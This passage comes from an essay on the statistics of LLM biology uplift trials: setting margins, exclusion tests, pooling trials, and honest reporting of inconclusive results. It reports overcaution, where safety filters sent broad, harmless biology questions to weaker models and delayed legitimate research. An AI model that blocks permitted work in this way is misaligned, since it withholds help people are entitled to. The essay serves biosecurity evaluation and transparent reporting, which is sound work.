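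| Claude Opus 4.6 | Written biology reports by 20 PhDs | A significant difference, with some participants fully succeeding | About 2×; no plan broadly judged likely to succeed |

These ratios are hard to reuse as margins because none comes from a wet-lab trial and they compare average scores rather than success rates. In the Opus 4 trial, the internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have given a ratio of only 4, below the trial's own 5× threshold.

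In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic judged that the estimated ratio of 2.53, though below the acceptable limit of 2.8, was too close to it to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The published figures support this judgment. Scores were 63% ± 13% with the model and 25% ± 13% without it. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the one-sided upper bound for the ratio is about 3.4, well above the limit. If they are standard errors, the bound is even higher.

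The Opus 4.5 trial shows why a team should compare the upper bound, not the estimate, with the threshold. Anthropic had preregistered a ratio above 2 as an important signal and found 1.97. If the true ratio were exactly 2, a rule based on the estimate would miss that signal in about half of trials. This comparison did not decide the matter alone, because Anthropic had other evidence to consider, described its thresholds as highly conservative and planned further work.

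The 20-person trial has a more serious problem, because its threshold treated a result as a concern only if the difference was statistically significant. Under this rule, a smaller trial is more likely to clear the model. The requirement that some participants fully succeed made sense as a separate check, and no participant did.

Anthropic also lowered the failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 between the two protocol trials, so a model now has to help people avoid more errors before it raises concern. Anthropic said the new number better reflects how hard it is to carry out a protocol in a laboratory. Opus 4.6 would have passed under either threshold. But changing the threshold between trials makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company's judgement improved or the change was just convenient.

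Anthropic's more recent thresholds are stated in words, not numbers. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 as the ability to functionally replace rare expert talent. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached only CB-1. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's threshold for novel weapons previously covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. No trial can rule out that a model could "functionally replace" expert talent until someone defines that ability as a specific task and a numerical threshold.

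### Choosing a margin

Medical conventions are a poor guide to choosing the margin. Pawel and colleagues note that drug researchers commonly use a margin of 1.25 when comparing two versions of a medicine, and cancer researchers often use 1.3. On Active Site's primary endpoint, a margin of 1.25 would require about 7,000 novices. Stahel's suggested default, roughly a 10% change, would require about 35,000. Stahel acknowledges that this default is arbitrary and prefers a threshold based on the subject matter.

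One basis for choosing a margin is the effect of uplift on real-world risk. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A government that wanted to rule out a doubling of that risk could start from a margin of 5, which a trial of Active Site's size can test. This is a very rough guide because it rests on opinion about an event on which there is little data, and a government might well refuse to accept any increase close to a doubling.

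The margin also has to match the task. Because effects on independent steps multiply, a margin of 2 for a single task would allow an eightfold rise over a sequence of three. Hong and colleagues write that their pooled analysis excludes average uplift above 2.6-fold on a typical task, but uplift of that size on each of several steps could have a very large combined effect.

A margin can be a ratio or a difference in percentage points, and the choice matters most when success is rare. A doubling from 0.5% adds half a point, a doubling from 6.6% adds 6.6 points, and a doubling from 55% is impossible. A difference in points shows how many more people would succeed out of a given number who try. But Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain, so the gain in points would probably be smaller outside the trial. A ratio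 may carry over better, though nobody has tested this, and it can't be calculated if no one in the internet arm succeeds.

Whether a trial rules out an effect can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Active Site's one-sided upper bound is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points, so the trial excludes a gain of 6.6 points. It does not exclude a doubling, because the true base rate may be well below the observed 6.6%, and doubling a lower rate would be a smaller gain. Excluding a gain of 6.6 points also takes about 175 people per arm, half as many as excluding a doubling.

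The company whose model is being tested should not set the margin alone. It knows the model best, but a larger margin makes its product easier to clear. A government body or an independent panel could set the margin before the trial, based on the threat model. It should not choose a margin just because the budget allows a trial large enough to exclude it. With 77 people per arm and no true effect, a trial has 80% power to exclude a rise of about 4.5-fold, but a fourfold rise might still be unacceptable.

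### False all-clears and false alarms

In SecureBio's article on evaluations, Götting argues that wrongly ruling out a biological risk is much worse than wrongly raising an alarm, because a false alarm leads to unnecessary restrictions that a company can lift later, while a missed risk could contribute to a catastrophe. Götting adds that people may read a trial as showing no risk when its design couldn't detect one.

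This argument favours exclusion tests. An ordinary test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% but does not limit the chance of missing a real effect. An exclusion test limits to 5% the chance of wrongly clearing a model whose effect is at or above the margin. The chance that it fails to clear a harmless model depends on the sample size.

The strength of the case depends on how much worse a false all-clear is than a false alarm. If it is k times as bad, a company should relax its safeguards only when the probability of dangerous uplift is below 1 / (1 + k), which is 17% when k is 5 and 1% when k is 100.

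Suppose a company starts with a 30% probability that its model doubles the success rate and a 70% probability that it has no effect. The Active Site result (Bayes factor 2.4) would reduce the 30% to about 15%, and a second identical result would reduce it to 7%. If k is 5, the first trial would be enough to relax the safeguards, but if k is 100, the company would need five such trials. People who agree on the data can therefore disagree about whether to relax the safeguards.

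Anthropic explains in its article on biorisk that it applies stricter safeguards to models for which it can't rule out meaningful help to threat actors. Such a rule can also hinder legitimate users. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. The news site Forkast reports that an update reduced these diversions for harmless questions by roughly 85%. According to Forkast, questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to a less capable model, and Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Delays to research on vaccines and medicines can also lead to deaths, although these are harder to see than an attack.

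The rule would also make trials pointless if applied without limit. No trial can exclude every possible uplift, and excluding even a 1.5-fold rise would take about 14 times as many people as the largest trial so far. If a company demands that much before it will relax any safeguard, no affordable trial can change its decision. It is better to state a margin that a feasible trial could exclude, and to defend that margin openly. If no feasible trial could exclude a defensible margin, the decision has to rest on other evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 already rests mostly on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts probe what the model can do.

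## Getting more evidence for the same money

The Active Site trial's primary endpoint yielded nine successes and 144 failures from about 22,600 hours of laboratory work. The team also recorded how far each participant got with each task, how long success took, and what people asked the models. These records contain more information than the pass/fail results, and analysing them costs very little compared with another trial. A funder who can pay for several trials can also plan them so that their results can be combined.

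### How far each person got

Hong and colleagues divided four of the five tasks (all but micropipetting) into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and producing a first usable sample. A larger share of the LLM arm completed every step except the last one in cloning. (Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 in its own summary.)

The LLM arm's 21 wins in 22 steps are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to 21, because the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so if using a model only led a few more people to start, the LLM arm would tend to be ahead at every later step as well. The tasks are linked too, since the same people attempted all of them and only those who passed cell culture could try virus production. Treating the steps as 22 independent coin flips, which would produce a score of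 21 or better about once in 180,000 tries, therefore overstates the evidence.

The score also depends on where the researchers set the threshold for each step. Before the trial, the team registered one intermediate milestone per task. The LLM arm did better on three of the four, with one-sided p-values of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.31. On the fourth, virus production, ten people in each arm reached the milestone. The later list of 22 steps used an easier threshold at that stage, and the LLM arm did better on it. The original milestone was also odd, because only ten people in the LLM arm reached it, although it was meant to mark the halfway point and 14 passed the whole task.

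An ordinal model avoids counting the same progress several times. It uses one number per participant, the furthest step reached, and estimates a single effect of the LLM on progress through the task:

log odds of reaching step k or beyond = aₖ + b × (1 in the LLM arm, 0 in the internet arm).

Each step has its own difficulty aₖ, but b is the same for all of them, so people who stall early and people who nearly finish all contribute to one estimate. Hong and colleagues fitted this model to each task separately, and the probability that the LLM helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

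A standard formula shows how many participants this can save. If p̄ᵢ is the share of all participants who end at level i, then

n per arm = 6 (z_α + z_β)² / [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σ p̄ᵢ³)].

Scoring participants on several levels of progress instead of pass/fail can reduce the number of people a trial needs. To detect an odds ratio of 2 with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, a trial with a pass/fail outcome needs about 290 people per arm if 10% of participants pass and about 100 if half pass. With six levels and participants spread evenly over them, it needs about 80 per arm, which is close to the size of Active Site's arms. Real participants get stuck at the same few steps, so the reduction would be smaller.

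The saving depends on the model helping equally at every step, which it probably didn't do in cloning. The LLM arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet arm, but got the materials right at a similar rate and finished slightly less often. An average over those steps would count progress by participants who still failed. That progress may matter if more practice would have turned it into success, as Hong and colleagues suggest it might, but the trial ended too early to test this.

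### How long success took

Pass/fail scoring treats someone who succeeds in the third week the same as someone who succeeds on the last day. To use the timing, Hong and colleagues compared the average number of days before success, counting the study's full 53 days for anyone who never succeeded. For cell culture, the average was 39.3 days in the internet arm and 33.3 in the LLM arm, a difference of 6.0 days (95% interval 1.0 to 11.1). Because the average includes people who never succeeded, part of the gap comes from the LLM arm's higher pass rate, and successful participants were not necessarily six days faster.

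A log-rank test, which compares the two arms' success over time, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.012 for cell culture, compared with 0.059 for the pass rates alone. The team had planned to analyse timing before it learned who was in which arm, which makes the result less suspect than if the analysis had been devised afterwards. But some of the difference in p-values may come from the treatment of dropouts. The main analysis counted them as failures, while the timing analysis assumed that they would have succeeded at the same rate as those who stayed.

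Timing adds little when hardly anyone succeeds, because the power of a log-rank test depends on the number of successes:

successes needed = 4 (z_α + z_β)² / (ln HR)²,

where HR, the hazard ratio, is how much faster people in the LLM arm who haven't yet succeeded start to do so. Detecting a doubling takes about 52 successes in total. Cell culture had 95, enough to detect a 1.7-fold increase with 80% power. The primary endpoint had nine, enough only for a fivefold increase, and the two arms' average times differed by a tenth of a day.

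Participants also chose which task to work on each day, so a late success in cell culture may only mean that someone spent more time on cloning. For this reason, Hong and colleagues treat the timings as a measure of general efficiency. Six days also may not matter for security, since an attacker with no deadline could take longer.

### Pooling the five tasks

The most ambitious reanalysis combines all five tasks in one hierarchical Bayesian model. The model gives each task its own difficulty, each participant a skill level that carries over between tasks, and the LLM a separate effect on each task. It treats those effects as related, so evidence about one task shifts the estimates for the others.

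How far an estimate shifts depends on its precision. In a simple version of the method,

pooled estimate = w × (the task's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average over tasks), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the task's own estimate and τ is the typical variation in the true effect between tasks, both measured on the logarithm of the risk ratio. If τ is 0.3, w is 0.84 for cell culture, which has a standard error of about 0.13, so its estimate barely moves. For cloning, which has a standard error of about 0.35, w is 0.42, so its risk ratio would move from 0.85 to about 1.14, more than halfway towards an average of 1.42.

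Hong and colleagues' full model estimates a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), whereas the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate changed direction because the nine people who finished all three tasks have less influence in the model than the hundreds of results on separate tasks.

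On a logarithmic scale, the model's interval for the core sequence is about half as wide as the raw interval. Halving an interval normally takes four times as many people, so if the model's assumptions hold, the reanalysis is as precise as a trial of nearly 600 novices.

The estimates depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions, though. The model lets results from cell culture and micropipetting raise the estimate for cloning, where the transcripts show the AI models giving bad advice. It also has data from only five tasks to estimate how much the effects vary. Hong and colleagues chose it from four candidates after seeing the results, by testing how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. That test strongly favoured models that allow for differences in skill, but it barely distinguished models that treat task effects as related from those that treat them as unrelated.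 All four candidates gave similar overall estimates but disagreed about individual tasks.

A rerun could remove one of these weaknesses by registering the same model in advance, which would make the 1.42 a prediction to test. A registered pooled analysis might even be a better primary endpoint than the full sequence, if the sponsor is willing to base its decision on a typical task.

### Adjusting for skill

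If researchers measure participants' ability before random assignment, they can correct for chance imbalance between the arms and remove some of the random variation in the results.

The best candidate for adjustment in the Active Site data is nonverbal reasoning. Each standard deviation increase in its score was associated with 1.91 times the odds of passing cell culture (95% interval 1.24 to 2.94). An association that strong explains about a tenth of the variation in who passes, so adjusting for it would make a trial of 153 people about as precise as one of 168. Adding 15 participants would cost $75,000 to $135,000, far more than a short test. For the core sequence, where passes are rare, the same association would explain only 2% or 3% of the variation.

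Active Site couldn't make this adjustment properly because it gave the test, which 127 people took, at the end of the study. By then the groups had been treated differently for eight weeks, so the scores were not a true baseline, and most of the people who left had no score. A rerun should give the test before random assignment.

Prior biology experience had almost no link with success in cell culture (an odds ratio of 1.02), but all the participants were close to beginners, so there was little experience to compare. Models that allowed for differences in skill fitted much better, so there must be large differences between people that a baseline test could capture. A short practical exercise might capture more of them than a reasoning test, but nobody has tried this in a wet-lab trial.

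### Description instead of hypothesis tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, conclude that "seeking out statistical power" makes no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They want researchers instead to record the number and type of mistakes at every stage, and to treat observations of how people use the AI as being as important as success rates. They also argue that regulators and developers do not currently need a single go/no-go answer from such a study.

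The pilot team's own observations support part of this case, because they revealed problems that a p-value would not have. An early version of the pilot used a ChatGPT model with video and voice, which kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. ChatGPT o1 seemed to stop inventing buttons, but its long answers slowed people down. From ten or so volunteers, the team learned that instructions for specific equipment are a weak point, and it suggests that, as a safeguard, models could refuse to give them.

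They also recommend dividing the work into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. This would help a statistical trial just as much. In Active Site's trial, only the 95 people who passed cell culture could go on to virus production, whereas a segmented trial would have had results from everyone. The drawback is that the results would be weaker evidence of whether people can complete the full sequence, since no one would have to carry their own work through it.

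A proposed rule of thumb is that the LLM arm should be about as large as one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up on the AI after a failure. If a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the arm needs at least 100 people, so that the study can detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. However, 100 people have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success, and a 95% chance takes about 300. The rule also equates one person trying 100 times with 100 people trying once, although a persistent person learns from failure. And a success in the LLM arm shows uplift only if people without a model would have failed.

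The main objection to Romero-Severson and colleagues' view is that a company deciding whether to relax a safeguard has to know roughly how much the model helps, and it can't learn from a list of mistakes whether uplift is 1.2-fold or fivefold. Variation between people is also a reason to use random assignment and to report a confidence interval, which shows how much that variation could have distorted the result. They have a good point about significance tests in tiny studies, but a team can drop the test and still report an estimate with its uncertainty. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since they also call for large studies, possibly run by a consortium, from which researchers could build cheaper benchmarks.

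Close observation is expensive at that scale. Assigning one observer to each participant for the whole Active Site trial would have taken about 24,000 hours. At the $26.25 an hour that Active Site later offered technicians, this would have cost roughly $630,000, enough to add 70 to 125 participants. Chat logs and laboratory notebooks cost much less because participants produce them anyway, but someone still has to read them. In an article for METR, Righetti lists finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of text among the problems that future trials must solve.

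AI may help here too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, used an LLM with a codebook to label novices' accounts of their work. The labels recorded, for instance, whether a novice had simply asked a model for the right option, doubted its answer or consulted other sources. A wet-lab team could label thousands of conversations this way, but people should check a sample, particularly if the labelling model comes from the company whose product is being tested.

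### What the transcripts revealed

The study by Rodriguez and colleagues, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, shows how much a close reading can change the interpretation of a trial. They examined the cloning task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting the lab work. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM arm who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. The other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench, which looks like strong evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle.

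The records were misleading because many participants had requested several materials at once, including the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person used in the final attempt. Only 17 of the 44 apparent hands-on failures came from people whose choices could have worked.

The other 27 failures began before the laboratory work. Bad advice from the models probably explains many of them, although a participant could also have misread good advice or given the model too little information. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models performed much worse than 2026 models on poorly written prompts, which novices tend to write.

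The team picked this part of the task because it expected models to be useful there and could easily check the answers. That made model errors easier to find, but their frequency here is a poor guide to how common they were elsewhere. SecureBio had also already argued against relying on tacit knowledge, in an article by Jia and colleagues that appeared nine days before the transcript study and shares an author with it. None of this undermines the notebook counts, but a recount by people with no stake in the argument would be cheap and worthwhile.

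A transcript study can replace some of the work of a rerun. It can show where people failed, and researchers can put the same questions to each new model within days to see whether it repeats an old mistake. It can't show what participants would have done with better answers, because they would have asked different follow-up questions and some would have failed later for other reasons.

The study gives planners a better guess about the next trial. If all 60 people had made workable choices and 41% had succeeded, as among the 29 who did choose well, about 25 of the 77 people in the LLM arm would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the internet arm. By the usual formula, detecting this difference takes about 120 people per arm. Since the 41% comes only from people who chose well, the guess is probably optimistic, and only a new trial could test it.

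### Adding up several trials

Hedges and Schauer showed how hard it is to test whether two trials agree. Estimating the effect from all the trials together is much easier. A meta-analysis averages the results and gives more weight to the more precise ones, usually in proportion to 1/v, where v is the variance of a trial's estimate. If k trials of the same size measure the same effect, the variance of the average is v/k.

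Detecting a doubling from the 6.6% base rate takes about 250 people per arm, 3.3 times as many as Active Site had. Three trials of 153 people each would together have 77% power to detect it, and four would have about 87%. Detecting a 1.4-fold rise takes 1,290 people per arm, or about 17 such trials, which would cost about $32 million. With two-sided tests, detecting a doubling takes 4.2 times as many people per arm as Active Site had, and detecting a 1.4-fold rise takes about 21 trials.

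Combining the four trials is much more likely to reveal an effect than judging each one separately. If the model doubles the success rate, each trial has less than a one-in-three chance of a significant result under Fisher's test. Typically, one trial would be significant and three would not, while the combined result would usually be significant.

Counting the Active Site trial as the first of the four lowers the chance of a significant combined result, because its result is already known and slightly favoured the internet arm. If a model doubles the success rate and three more trials follow, that chance is only about 62%. Getting back to 80% takes four or five more trials instead of three.

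These figures assume that the true effect is the same everywhere. If it varies between trials with a standard deviation of τ on the logarithmic scale, the variance of the average becomes

(v + τ²) / k,

and the number of trials needed is

k = (z_α + z_β)² (v + τ²) / (ln R)²,

where R is the risk ratio to detect. For trials of 153 people this gives:

| Typical variation in the true ratio between trials | Trials to detect a doubling | Trials to detect a 1.4-fold rise |
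|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 17 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 21 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 26 |
| Twofold | 9.7 | 43 |

Working with ratios instead of percentage points raises the figure from 3.3 to 3.5. The small numbers in the table are optimistic, because a team would have to estimate τ from the same few trials and should use a stricter threshold to allow for the error in that estimate.

Making each trial larger reduces v, the sampling variance within a trial, but not τ², the variance in the true effect between trials. If the true ratio typically varies twofold between trials, detecting a doubling takes more than six trials, however many people each one enrols. Spreading a fixed number of participants over several sites is then better, although each new site adds fixed costs. If sites differ little, one big site is cheaper.

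Teams should agree on the combined analysis before any of them has results. They need to use the same tasks, pass thresholds and treatment of dropouts, and to list every trial that will count. Otherwise someone can choose which trials to include after seeing the results. A sponsor that pays for four trials of a model that provides no uplift has a 19% chance of at least one significant result, but a planned analysis would include all four trials.

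### One internet arm for several models

A company with four models to test could run four separate two-arm trials, or one trial with four LLM arms and a shared internet arm. With 76 or 77 people in each arm, the single trial cuts the number of participants from 612 to about 383 without widening the interval for any model.

The internet arm should be larger than the others because every comparison uses it. If results vary about equally in all the arms, its best size is √K times that of each LLM arm, where K is the number of models. With four models, the internet arm should be twice as large as each LLM arm. About 57 people in each LLM arm and 115 in the internet arm would give the same precision with 344 participants.

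If the participants in the shared internet arm happen to do poorly, every model compared with it looks helpful, so four positive results are weaker evidence than they seem. The arms also have to run at the same time.

Reusing the 2025 internet arm for a 2026 model would save even more, but it would be risky because the new recruits might be slightly more capable. If 10% of them would complete the core sequence unaided, instead of 6.6%, a useless model would appear to raise the success rate 1.5-fold. Analysts can give old results partial weight, but they need at least a small new internet arm to check whether the base rate has changed.

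### Stopping early and recruiting continuously

A trial with 560 novices would need four rounds in a laboratory like Active Site's, so its sponsor could check the results after two rounds and stop if they were already clear. But repeated checks raise the risk of a false positive. With a one-sided 5% test at each check, the total risk is about 8% for two checks and 13% for five.

Sequential designs prevent this by setting stricter thresholds in advance. In a common version with two analyses, the p-value must be below about 0.009 at the halfway point or about 0.047 at the end, which keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5%. If the model triples the success rate, roughly four in five such trials would stop halfway and save $1.4 million to $2.5 million in participant costs. If it only doubles the rate, a little over a quarter would stop early.

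Stopping early for success tends to exaggerate the effect, just as a significant result from a small trial does. In the doubling example, any trial that stopped for success at the halfway point would overstate the gain by at least a quarter. A sponsor should be even more careful about stopping because there seems to be no effect, since the result would usually be inconclusive. A safer rule is to stop and report a reassuring result only when the upper bound has fallen below the margin, again with an adjustment for repeated looks. An independent committee should review the interim results so that the people running the trial stay blind to them.

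In the METR article, Righetti suggests running a continuous trial. A team would then pay most of its fixed costs once, and its estimate of the base rate would keep improving. The team would have to keep assigning some new recruits to the internet arm, so that it could compare each model's users with internet-arm participants from the same period.

The difficulty is that recruiting the 500 people needed to detect a doubling would take more than three years at about 150 a year, roughly the pace of Active Site's two rounds in 2026. By then, the first models tested would be long obsolete. To estimate the current model's uplift, analysts would have to use data from earlier models, for instance by assuming that uplift changes smoothly over time. That assumption would fail if a new model were suddenly far more helpful than the last, which is the case that matters most.

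### Pooling results without sharing raw data

Companies may be unwilling to share transcripts or participants' records, but a basic meta-analysis needs only four numbers from each trial: the successes and the number of participants in each arm. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way to combine such counts, gives

pooled risk ratio = Σ(aᵢ n₀ᵢ / Nᵢ) / Σ(cᵢ n₁ᵢ / Nᵢ).

In trial i, aᵢ of the n₁ᵢ people in the LLM arm succeed, cᵢ of the n₀ᵢ people in the internet arm succeed, and Nᵢ is the total number of participants.

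The Active Site trial had four successes against five, and the imaginary rerun had 13 against five. Pooling them gives a numerator of 17 × 76 / 153, or 8.44, and a denominator of 10 × 77 / 153, or 5.03. The pooled ratio is 1.68, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 3.5, so the two trials, which seem to contradict each other, are together compatible with no effect, a doubling or a tripling.

Adding up the raw totals instead can show an effect where none exists. For example, an easy site might have 60 people in the LLM arm and 20 in the internet arm, with half of each arm succeeding. A hard site might have 20 in the LLM arm and 60 in the internet arm, with 10% of each succeeding. The model makes no difference at either site, but the combined totals are 32 of 80 for the LLM arms and 16 of 80 for the internet arms, so the model appears to double the success rate. The Mantel–Haenszel method compares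 people only within each site and gives a ratio of exactly 1.

The ordinal model needs only the number of people in each arm who stopped at each step, which means 12 numbers per trial for a task with five steps. Teams that agreed on the steps in advance could therefore pool their evidence about partial progress by sharing these counts, without revealing any individual's work. They would still need the underlying records to adjust for baseline skill, reread transcripts or check each other's scoring.

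If a sponsor won't release even its counts to the other teams, a trusted body such as a government institute could collect every team's counts and publish only the combined result. With only two trials, this wouldn't hide either team's counts from the other, because each could subtract its own from the total.

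## Reporting an inconclusive rerun that is confidential

In a hypothetical rerun of the Active Site trial, a company secretly tests 120 novices. Eight of the 60 in the LLM arm complete the core sequence, compared with five of the 60 in the internet arm. The risk ratio is 1.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 4.6, and the one-sided p-value is 0.28. The company announces that its trial found "no significant uplift". This is true and will reassure most readers, but the counts are slightly more consistent with the LLM doubling novices' success rate than with it making no difference.

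### What "no significant uplift" is worth

To see how much the phrase tells a reader, compare how often a trial would lead to it if the model had no effect and how often if the model doubled the success rate. The ratio of those probabilities is a Bayes factor. At a base rate of 6.6%, using Fisher's test, it depends heavily on the size of the trial:

| People per arm | Chance of "no significant uplift" if the model has no effect | Chance if it doubles the success rate | Bayes factor for no effect |
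|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1.0 |
| 60 | 98% | 76% | 1.3 |
| 280 | 96% | 20% | Nearly 5 |

A reader who doesn't know the size of the trial can't tell whether the phrase is fairly good evidence or none at all.

With 60 people per arm, the phrase favours no effect over a doubling of the success rate by 1.3 to 1. The counts, eight successes against five, favour a doubling by about the same ratio, since that split has a probability of 20.7% if the model doubles the success rate and 15.7% if it makes no difference. A company that publishes the phrase and withholds the counts therefore moves its readers towards no effect when the counts would move them towards a doubling. It could have used the same phrase for any result up to 12 successes against five, a ratio of 2.4.

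If a trial is secret, outsiders also can't tell which comparison the phrase describes. Had the Active Site trial been secret, its sponsor could have announced as the main result either the core sequence, where the LLM arm did no better, or cell culture among regular attenders, where it did significantly better. The sponsor could also have dropped a task or lowered a pass mark after seeing the data, and outsiders could not have known that the plan had changed.

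### A verdict with three possible values

"Significant" and "not significant" are too few categories, because the second covers both trials that rule out a worrying effect and trials that learn almost nothing. A sponsor can separate them with a rule that it fixes in advance, along with the margin:

1. If the planned one-sided test is significant, the verdict is *uplift shown*.
2. If the one-sided 95% upper bound is below the margin, the verdict is *uplift above the margin ruled out*.
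3. If neither is true, the verdict is *inconclusive*.

With a margin of 2, the rule gives these verdicts for four invented results:

| LLM arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio (90% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 2.6 (1.15 to 5.9) | Uplift shown |
| 26 of 364 | 24 of 364 | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) | Uplift above the margin ruled out |
| 8 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 1.6 (0.66 to 3.9) | Inconclusive |
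| 130 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 1.3 (1.06 to 1.6) | Uplift shown, but not above the margin |

The table uses 90% intervals because their upper limit is the one-sided 95% bound. A large trial can meet both conditions, as in the last row, and its sponsor should then report both verdicts. "Uplift shown" doesn't mean the uplift reaches the margin. With 13 successes against five, for example, the true ratio could be as low as 1.15.

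The rule works only if someone wrote down the margin before seeing the data. The upper bound for the company's rerun is 3.9, so if the company chose its margin afterwards, it could pick 4 and claim to have ruled out any uplift that matters.

Even careful teams sometimes claim more than this rule allows. With a margin of 2, the Active Site trial's primary result is inconclusive, because its upper bound is about 2.2. Yet Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". Whether that is fair depends on what "substantially" means, but readers can judge for themselves because the abstract also gives the success rate in each arm.

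### What to state when the tasks stay secret

None of the numbers behind a verdict describes a laboratory method, so a sponsor can publish everything in this table while withholding the tasks, materials and transcripts. The rerun is invented, including its dropouts and panel.

| Item | Entry for the invented rerun | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and successes in each arm | 8 of 60 with the model, 5 of 60 without | They can recalculate the other figures |
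| Estimate and interval | Risk ratio 1.6 (0.56 to 4.6); gain of 5 percentage points (−7 to 17) | The width of the interval shows how little the trial settled |
| Margin, and when it was set | A risk ratio of 2, chosen by an outside panel before recruitment | A margin chosen later can produce almost any verdict |
| Power at the margin | 24% to detect a doubling; about 26% to rule one out if the model has no effect | A trial that could hardly have found an effect is poor evidence against one |
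| Models and safeguards | Exact version, unchanged throughout; safety filters off | A filtered model may refuse to help, which would hide what it can do |
| Dropouts | 9 with the model, 8 without, all counted as failures | Uneven losses can create or hide a difference |
| Changes to the plan | Each change, with its date and reason, and whether anyone yet knew the results by arm | Readers can judge whether the data influenced the change |
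| Combined estimate with earlier trials | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.7) with the Active Site trial | One small result means little by itself |

The power figures should come from the planned base rate and the margin. Some analysts instead calculate power from the effect they observed, but that only restates the p-value. The planned figures in the table show that a trial of this size will be inconclusive about seven times in ten, whether the model has no effect or doubles the success rate, and the company could have known that before it recruited anyone.

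Medical journals have long asked for most of this. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 checklist of information to include when reporting a randomised trial*, list 30 items, including the result for each group with its precision and any important changes after the trial began. They also ask researchers to discuss imprecision among the trial's limitations and to interpret the result in light of other evidence. The Active Site team followed this standard. However, CONSORT is a guide to writing a full public report, so it offers little help to a sponsor that has decided not to publish one.

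McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) address that problem more directly in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how AI companies report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and its developers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under one criterion, a company reports which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether it set those thresholds before or after running the test. A company that withholds sensitive details can still meet the standard if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in its report.

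STREAM's main criteria cover benchmarks, not trials with people. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed researchers who had run uplift trials, but give only provisional advice on reporting them. They advise that a report should make clear what the study did and didn't have the power to show. They also warn that organisations may use their own employees or people with a security clearance, who may know more than the novices they stand in for. A confidential trial may have nobody else to recruit, so its public report should say what kind of people took part. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a weak trial can meet it in full by describing its weaknesses.

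### Changing the plan in the open

The Active Site trial is a good model for reporting changes. Its team registered a plan before the participants started and a detailed analysis plan during the trial, before the analysts knew who was in which arm. Hong and colleagues then listed in their paper what changed between the plans and the final analysis.

The team's biggest statistical change was replacing the z-test with Fisher's exact test, because successes were so few. This made no difference to the primary result, where the LLM arm had fewer successes than the internet arm. But it moved the trial's most promising result, cell culture, from just inside the significance threshold to just outside it. In cell culture, 53 of 77 passed in the LLM arm and 42 of 76 in the internet arm, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.04 with the original test and 0.059 with Fisher's. Some software adds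 a correction to the z-test that removes this difference.

The team disclosed this change, its reason and its timing, and anyone can redo the calculation from the published counts. If the team had kept the change secret, a critic who discovered it might reasonably have suspected an attempt to bury a finding. The reason was sound for the primary endpoint, which had nine successes. It was weaker for cell culture, which had 95, although using one test throughout has some merit.

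The team also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original value after the trial had ended. This would normally be a serious warning sign, especially since virus production is part of the primary endpoint. The LLM arm had four successes and the other arm had five, so a new pass mark that let through two more people from the LLM arm would have reversed the direction of the result. The change is acceptable because the team didn't know who was in which arm and based the new pass mark on what its own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. The safest practice is to report the results under both pass marks, so that readers can see whether the change mattered.

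A team reporting a confidential rerun can follow this example without revealing the tasks. It could write, for instance, "We lowered the pass mark for one of the three tasks after the last session, before learning the group assignments, because the supplies made the original mark unrealistic. The verdict is the same under both marks."

### Three summaries of the same result

A company's press office might summarise the invented rerun like this:

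> A rigorous new randomized trial found no significant uplift from our model. This confirms the largest public study, which also found that AI does not help novices in the laboratory.

A campaign group with access to the same numbers might write:

> Secret company tests show that novices with AI were 60% more likely to complete dangerous laboratory work.

The press office treats two inconclusive results as proof of safety, and the campaign group leaves out the interval, which includes no effect at all. Both would be harder to write if the company had first published something like this:

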